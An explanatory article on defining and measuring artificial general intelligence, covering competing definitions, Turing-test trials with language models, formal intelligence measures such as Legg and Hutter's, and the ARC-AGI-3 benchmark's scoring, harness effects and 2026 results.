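# How artificial general intelligence is defined and measured: capability profiles, composite indices and single tests

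## What does it mean to operationalise AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with abilities as broad as a person's. For most of the field's history, an AI program did only one job, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. A general system would handle many kinds of problems, including ones its makers had not anticipated. Companies, investors and governments often mean different things by the term. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that some older definitions had been met years before, while AI systems still lacked faculties essential to others.

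Nobody can directly measure the idea of "a machine as generally intelligent as a person". To operationalise the idea is to state which measurements would show that a machine fits it. The result is called an operational definition. For example, a doctor might define a fever as any temperature above 38 °C. This definition relies on a quantity to measure (body temperature), a group to compare with (healthy people) and a cut-off (38 °C). Another doctor may prefer a different cut-off, but two nurses who use the same rule and good thermometers will agree on who has a fever.

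An operational definition of AGI requires choosing what to measure, whom to compare the machine with, and what score is enough. Everyday phrases leave these choices unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. A machine might outperform passers-by but not accountants, or outperform people given ten minutes but not a week.

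The wording of a definition can shift forecasts by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues note, however, that even when people with similar training share a definition, they often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

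### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that new technologies, including AGI, would destabilise relations between armed states. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

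The term spread from a second, independent coinage. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about the phrase but liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

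In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) contrast AGI with "narrow AI", programs for specific tasks. An AGI, "loosely speaking", has some self-understanding and control over itself, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. They admitted that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term". They also rejected the name "Human-Level Intelligence", arguing that people's abilities vary so much from task to task that it seemed very hard to define a human level for machines built very differently.

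Gubrud focused on work that a machine could take over, while Goertzel and Pennachin focused on a machine's ability to learn what is new to it. Neither definition includes a test, and the 2007 one doesn't specify how capable a general system has to be. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, so they were already AGI if generality is the only requirement.

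### Four definitions in use

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's idea but covers the whole economy rather than just industrial and military work. The charter doesn't list the jobs, specify which humans to compare against, or set a score. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission without defining AGI, so the charter's wording remains the one to cite. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition in their forecasting work but require only performance "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough.

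A definition can be far more exact and still measure the wrong thing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An auditor could check that, but as Hendrycks and colleagues object, the iPhone has also generated billions, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

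"A Definition of AGI" requires an AGI to have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten areas, including mathematics, reading and writing, and the storage of long-term memories. Each area counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% signifies AGI. The definition covers only cognitive abilities, so it excludes physical skills and economic measures.

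Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure AGI against "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have", which they sort into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition. They propose to give the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The measured performance of such a group is called a human baseline. A system's percentile is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. They do not set a pass mark for AGI, but they regard a score below the median (the 50th percentile) in any faculty as a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want to scrutinise such a system further, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

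The remaining definition gives little weight to the knowledge and skills a system already has. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can learn, and just as efficiently. ARC Prize runs a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. ARC Prize accepts that no finite set of games could establish that a system can learn *any* skill, and it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. It uses the benchmarks to look for gaps between current AI and AGI, because a system that cannot learn the games as people do falls short of the definition.

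| Definition | Quantity | Comparison group | Sufficient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economically valuable work, with high autonomy | "Humans", not specified | Better than humans at "most" of it; no figure |
| ARC Prize | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Humans; on ARC-AGI-3, members of the public who completed each level | Human efficiency for any skill; no benchmark score suffices |
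| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognitive ability | A well-educated adult | 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | No fixed pass mark; below the median in any faculty is a significant weakness |

All four use people as the yardstick, which Goertzel and Pennachin had hoped to avoid, but they otherwise have little in common. Aguilera Briones discusses a similar set, made up of DeepMind's older Levels of AGI framework and the definitions of Hendrycks and of ARC's founder, François Chollet, and argues that they describe three different quantities rather than giving three estimates of the same one.

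### One system, several verdicts

Suppose an AI system outperforms the best mathematicians, handles other mental tasks at least as well as most educated adults, and forgets every night what happened that day. It has a jagged profile, meaning that it scores very high in some abilities and very low in others. This example is exaggerated, but the pattern is real. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage.

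The forgetful mathematician is not an AGI by their definition. Their memory questions include ones about the name of a person the system met the day before and the ending of a novel draft it saw that day. The mathematician would get all of them wrong, so its total could not exceed 90% even with full marks everywhere else. Under Burnell and colleagues' approach, it would fall far below the median in memory, so it would not match the generality of human intelligence.

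The OpenAI charter could well lead to the opposite answer, since plenty of paid work fits inside a day and an employer could hand the system a file of notes each morning. But the charter doesn't settle whether the jobs the system does better than people add up to "most" valuable work, which depends on how one counts them, or whether a worker who needs a full briefing every morning is "highly autonomous".

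A system could get a perfect score on ARC Prize's benchmark without meeting the organisation's definition of AGI. In ARC Prize's human testing, people attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so each game took roughly ten minutes. A system that retained nothing from one day to the next could still learn each game as efficiently as a person, but it could not learn the violin or a trade, which take people months of practice.

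The system could also be given a diary, meaning software that records each day's events and lets the model search them the next morning. This software is part of the harness, which is everything around a model during a test that governs its memory, tools and actions. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the diary might raise its memory score above the median and change the verdict. They concede that this is awkward, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They also want the human participants to have the same tools as the AI, so the people in the baseline would get diaries too. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths cover for its weaknesses, and they hold that retrieving facts from a database cannot replace an integrated memory.

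A harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. A reported score is therefore incomplete without a description of the harness.

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with real systems, testing the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human intelligence tests or learning efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and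 AI has advanced considerably since, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. The disagreement between them is harder to dismiss because it arises from the definitions measuring different things.

### When benchmarks wear out

Even a definition that everyone accepted would depend on benchmarks, which can become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Contamination occurs when a model is trained on the test items or close copies of them, so a high score may reflect remembered answers.

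Saturation and contamination are easy to confuse because both can produce scores near the top. A saturated benchmark may have measured the intended ability well but become too easy, and the remedy is a harder benchmark. When a benchmark is contaminated, the score is suspect because the same system might do badly on new questions of equal difficulty. Burnell and colleagues propose keeping test items private for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions, or asking similar new ones, to see whether the system still scores as well.

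### Single tests, profiles and indices

Researchers have taken three broad approaches to measuring general intelligence in machines. Some look for a single general test, one task or quantity that would be enough to reveal it. ARC Prize, for example, uses efficiency in learning new skills. The result of such a test is easy to understand, but it depends entirely on the choice of task. The forgetful mathematician would beat every human in a mathematics contest but score below a child on a few questions about yesterday.

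Burnell and colleagues propose a capability profile, which gives a separate score for each ability and so makes a gap such as missing memory easy to see. A profile cannot determine whether a system counts as AGI until someone sets a minimum score for each ability.

A composite index is one number calculated from the results of many benchmarks. It makes systems easy to rank and to follow over the years, but it can hide large differences between their abilities. The total score of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same problem, though it adds up areas of ability instead of benchmarks. The scoring is compensatory, which means that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth gets 90%, even if that zero means it has amnesia, and a system with 90% in all ten gets the same total. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost exactly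 this case, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

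## What have single tests of general intelligence tried to measure?

The oldest single test of machine intelligence is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then has to say which is the person. Turing offered the game as a clearer replacement for the question "Can machines think?" The interrogator can bring up chess, poetry, arithmetic or anything else that can be discussed in writing, so Turing expected that a machine would need very broad abilities to pass as a person.

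Later researchers have proposed practical feats, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and mathematical formulas for intelligence itself.

### The imitation game

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) explains that Turing started from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Turing set no simple pass mark, but the organisers of a 2014 event mistook this prediction for one and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. Most recent trials use a stricter standard, under which a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

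Several language models have now met that standard. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the persona, interrogators picked it over the real person in 73% of games. To check that interrogators were not just guessing, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which was picked far less often. The researchers later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, and models with the persona passed again.

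Temtsin and colleagues suspected that time limits had helped machines pass as human. They ran 37 games without a limit at a New Zealand university, using OpenAI's older GPT-4-Turbo, and interrogators identified the machine in 36 of them. However, interrogators who took longer were not significantly more accurate, and the researchers had prompted the model to write in formal language, which may have given it away. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit. They predicted that Finnish judges would identify GPT-5.2, because models train on relatively little Finnish, but the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. These games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though each included only about five questions. The older model and its prompt therefore seem to explain the New Zealand result better than the missing time limit does.

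| Trial | Time limit | AI system | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | ELIZA | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | None | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% (1 of 37) |
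| Segersven and Henttonen | None | GPT-5.2 | 44% (16 of 36) |

Temtsin and colleagues also staged Turing's original parlour game, and interrogators confused the man and the woman in 21 of 37 games (57%). GPT-5's 59% would meet even that standard, although the players and rules differed. Speech is harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) ran a speech version of the test, and human judges were right about 73% of the time.

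These results are weaker evidence about intelligence than Turing hoped. GPT-4.5's success rate halved without the persona, although its knowledge was the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In the Finnish trial, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of humanity in 23 verdicts, only two of which were correct. Benjamin Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

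Critics had made this point long before language models existed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that a machine has to fake typing errors and hide its speed at arithmetic to pass. They also report that a judge once mistook a person for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The philosopher Ned Block objected instead that a machine with no intelligence could in principle pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Nobody could build such a table, and Legg and Hutter reply that the same objection would rule out almost any test based on behaviour.

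### Coffee, a degree and a job

The imitation game leaves out everything that requires a body. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever enter a strange house and make a cup of coffee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the "coffee test" to this remark. Unlike a factory robot, which can repeat the same movements, a robot taking this test would have to find the kitchen, work out how an unfamiliar machine operates and search the cupboards for a mug. *AI how close are we*, from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, treats the test as shorthand for the "complexity and adaptability" that such a job demands.

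In 2012, Ben Goertzel proposed a harder test, in which a robot would enrol at a university, attend classes as other students do and earn a degree. Because a degree covers many subjects over several years, the robot's makers could not supply all the answers in advance, and the robot would have to keep learning from lectures, books and other people.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs people do. His lecture slides list a deliberately mixed sample of jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. The case that the test measures general intelligence depends on this variety, because the jobs have little in common except that people can learn them. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* describes the coffee test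 as a special case of the employment test.

Nilsson proposed to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure gives partial credit. But engineers could raise the fraction by writing a separate program for each job, and the fraction alone would not distinguish those programs from what Nilsson wanted, a single system that people could teach any job.

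### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for any agent, including one that has no language and nothing resembling a human body. They compared many experts' definitions and distilled them into a single idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

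- π (pi) is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
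- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. Almost everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well in simple environments, which carry the most weight.

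Suppose only three environments exist: two games with two buttons each, and chess. The complexities below are invented, and real chess would need a much longer program.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the left button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between the buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
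| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.138 |

The learner's total is 0.9 × 1/8 plus 0.8 × 1/32, which is about 140 times the chess program's. Legg and Hutter similarly rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, even for a simple agent. It covers infinitely many environments, and no procedure can find K for all of them. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition. They suggest that a practical test could estimate the score from randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness,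 2011) develops an estimate.

The score also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take only 2 bits and the button games 9 and 11. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.002, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter knew this could happen, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

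Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the score can be almost anything unless the reference machine is restricted in some way. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest on another, and any agent that a computer can run, however foolish, can come arbitrarily close to the highest. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, following the rule becomes the best strategy. Such machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of solving the problem of choosing a natural one.

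Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, adapted the idea into a practical test for people, animals and machines. They replaced the infinite sum with a small sample of environments, and Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can calculate. The environments must separate stronger agents from weaker ones, react immediately to what the agent does, and be balanced so that easy rewards do not inflate the average. The test adapts to the examinee's level, so it spends less time on tasks that are far too easy or too hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an "anytime" test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

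Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also gave complex environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score in the original formula, although nearly all environments are more complex. But their anytime test still depends on the choice of reference machine. They say it measures general intelligence if unbiased machines generate the environments, and someone has to decide which machines count as unbiased.

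### Skill and what it costs

In 2019 François Chollet, the founder of ARC, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by giving a system vast amounts of practice data or building in their own knowledge of the task. For example, a program can play perfect noughts and crosses by looking up a stored reply to every position, but the programmer worked out those replies. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) similarly argues that narrow AI reaches its goals through the ingenuity of programmers and data scientists.

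Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how much the tasks differed from any it had met before. Suppose two systems reach the same level in a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the faster learner is more intelligent, provided nobody built the rules into it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to test this kind of learning.

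Bennett (2025) points out in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that Chollet's mathematics resembles Legg and Hutter's. Both measures use Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate either one exactly. Bennett objects that both theories treat intelligence as a property of software. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the world in which it acts, so we can't determine how intelligent a system is from its program alone.

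Bennett instead follows the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. On this view an AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would decide what to investigate, plan and run useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. Both data and energy count as resources, whereas Chollet's measure covers only knowledge and experience.

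Legg and Hutter had rejected this approach. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their formula rewards an agent for learning from little data but ignores how much computation it uses. The difference matters little if a developer has plenty of data and computing power, but a great deal if a problem has only a handful of examples. Bennett argues that there are far more problems with few examples.

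Bennett's definition is difficult to turn into a test. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more, so the definition does not rank two systems that can each do something the other cannot. This is often the case when systems have jagged profiles. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) places today's AI scientists and human scientists in roughly this position, describing their abilities as complementary. People still have a better practical feel for experiments and are better at recognising which questions are important.

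### When narrow systems pass

Single tests remain attractive partly because their results are easy to understand. If the task is varied enough, the test should also be hard to pass by combining narrow skills, because developers can't foresee every kitchen or question the system might face.

But people have often been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that feats of memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence and are now trivial for a machine. Computers mastered chess largely through brute-force search. If the rules had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a program that exploited the fact that most IQ test questions come in a few formats, such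 as filling in a missing number. A person needs broad abilities to do well on such tests, but a machine may be able to reach the same answers without them.

The Turing test has a different weakness. Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-4.5 can do many kinds of task, such as writing software or summarising a contract, but interrogators rarely tested that breadth. Changing the model's persona was enough to make it pass where it had previously failed.

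Tests announced in advance are the easiest for a narrow system to pass, because developers can train for them. The coffee test offers some protection because the robot must work in an unfamiliar house. But kitchens are similar, and a company could train a robot on thousands of them and nothing else. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a robot that cannot cope with a new kitchen lacks an ability that most adults have.

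Generating new tasks for each test, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do, makes this kind of preparation harder. It also loses some of the simplicity that made single tests attractive, because the score now depends on how the designers generate and weight the tasks. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It also describes a proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage that would require success at eight of ten very different tasks.

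## What does a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 show?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. People disagree about whether to credit that score to the model alone or to the model together with the software around it, and about what the score implies for general intelligence.

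### The games

Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which ARC Prize introduced the benchmark, describes deliberately simple controls: up to five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine it with new rules.

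*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called LS20. The player carries a symbol around the board and must rotate it to match the symbol at the goal. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player sees only coloured shapes and has to learn all this by trying things out.

The designers assumed only very basic knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To limit wins by luck, they required that a program pressing keys at random win no more than once in 10,000 attempts beyond the easy first level. To avoid repetition, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

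Twenty-five of the games are public, so anyone can study them. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and made them harder and deliberately different from the public ones. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for an annual competition. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from the 55 games used to test commercial models.

### What happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2

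François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 with his theory of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

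By then ARC Prize suspected that models had learned the format. It had given Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles written as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code used in ARC puzzles. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the results. Keeping the test puzzles secret offers little protection if they closely resemble the public ones, which is why the private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ so much from the public set.

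### How a score is calculated

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of actions a machine needs with the number people needed when they saw the same game for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current procedure:

1. For each level, rank the people who completed it by how few actions they used, and take the middle person's count as the human baseline. If the number of people is even, take the less efficient of the middle two, so third place out of four.
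2. Divide the human baseline by the machine's count and square the result.
3. Cap the level's score at 115%. A level that the machine does not complete scores 0.
4. Average the levels of each game, counting level 1 once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on. The result cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the machine completed.
5. Average the games.

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.1 squared, or 1%. A machine that takes 20 actions gets 25%. In official tests, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human baseline, so a machine that needs 100 actions would score zero.

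The table works through an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 115% (capped) | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 49%. Even perfect play on the first four levels would have given the machine no more than 67%, because the final level carries a third of the weight.

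Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for hours or simulate thousands of moves in its own software without lowering its score. The score measures how much experience with the game a player needs, not how much computation it uses.

ARC Prize changed its scoring rules in April 2026. The baseline had been the second-best player on each level, which gave too much weight to lucky runs. Level scores had been capped at 100%, so excellent play on other levels could not make up for one poor level. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow level scores of up to 132%, but the paper's text and the current documentation both give a maximum of 115%.

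### What the human scores mean

To set the baselines, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. It did not select them for skill at puzzles. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person had one attempt per game and earned a $5 bonus for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed.

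ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least one person solved each game. Most people did much less well. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the public games that add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest of these games, but only two of 14 finished the hardest, and the private games are harder than the public ones. The human baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who did not finish it, so on the last levels of a difficult game it reflects the more successful players rather than the typical one.

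The forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to make the gap look impressive. The complaint has some merit because the scoring formula exaggerates the gap, but the gap would be large anyway. Suppose a model completed only the first of six levels in every game and took four times as many actions as the human baseline. It would score about 0.3% despite making some progress in every game. Without the squaring in the formula, it would still score only 1.2%.

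The same strictness makes a score near 100% more informative, because a machine cannot reach it by winning slowly or by excelling at some games and failing at others.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize later examined 160 replays by these two newer models to find out why they did so badly. The models often noticed what an action did without seeing why it mattered. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 discovered how to turn a bucket and dip it in paint, but never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern. Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger and other classics. Sometimes a model completed a level by luck and took a false theory into the next one.

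GPT-6 Astra played very differently. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of rules and wrote its plans in a shorthand it had made up, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for adjusting two mechanisms. With the best-performing harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

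Astra was efficient in other ways, but it was expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). On the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%, below the leading score of 81.2% from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

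| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Why the harness matters so much

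On the standard harness, only a model's visible notes carry over from one turn to the next, so its hidden reasoning is lost. The provider adapter instead uses memory features designed by the model's developer. One of OpenAI's features preserves the hidden reasoning, and another, called compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before it released Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly at simple puzzle games. Switching on the two memory features tripled the model's score. Sol then completed all six levels of the painting game, in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

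Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. With the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% as ARC Prize varied the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the 96.7% came with reasoning set to "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from remembering the history of the game.

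Comparing scores from different harnesses can therefore be misleading. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that only Sol's score came from the standard harness, and that TNW had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

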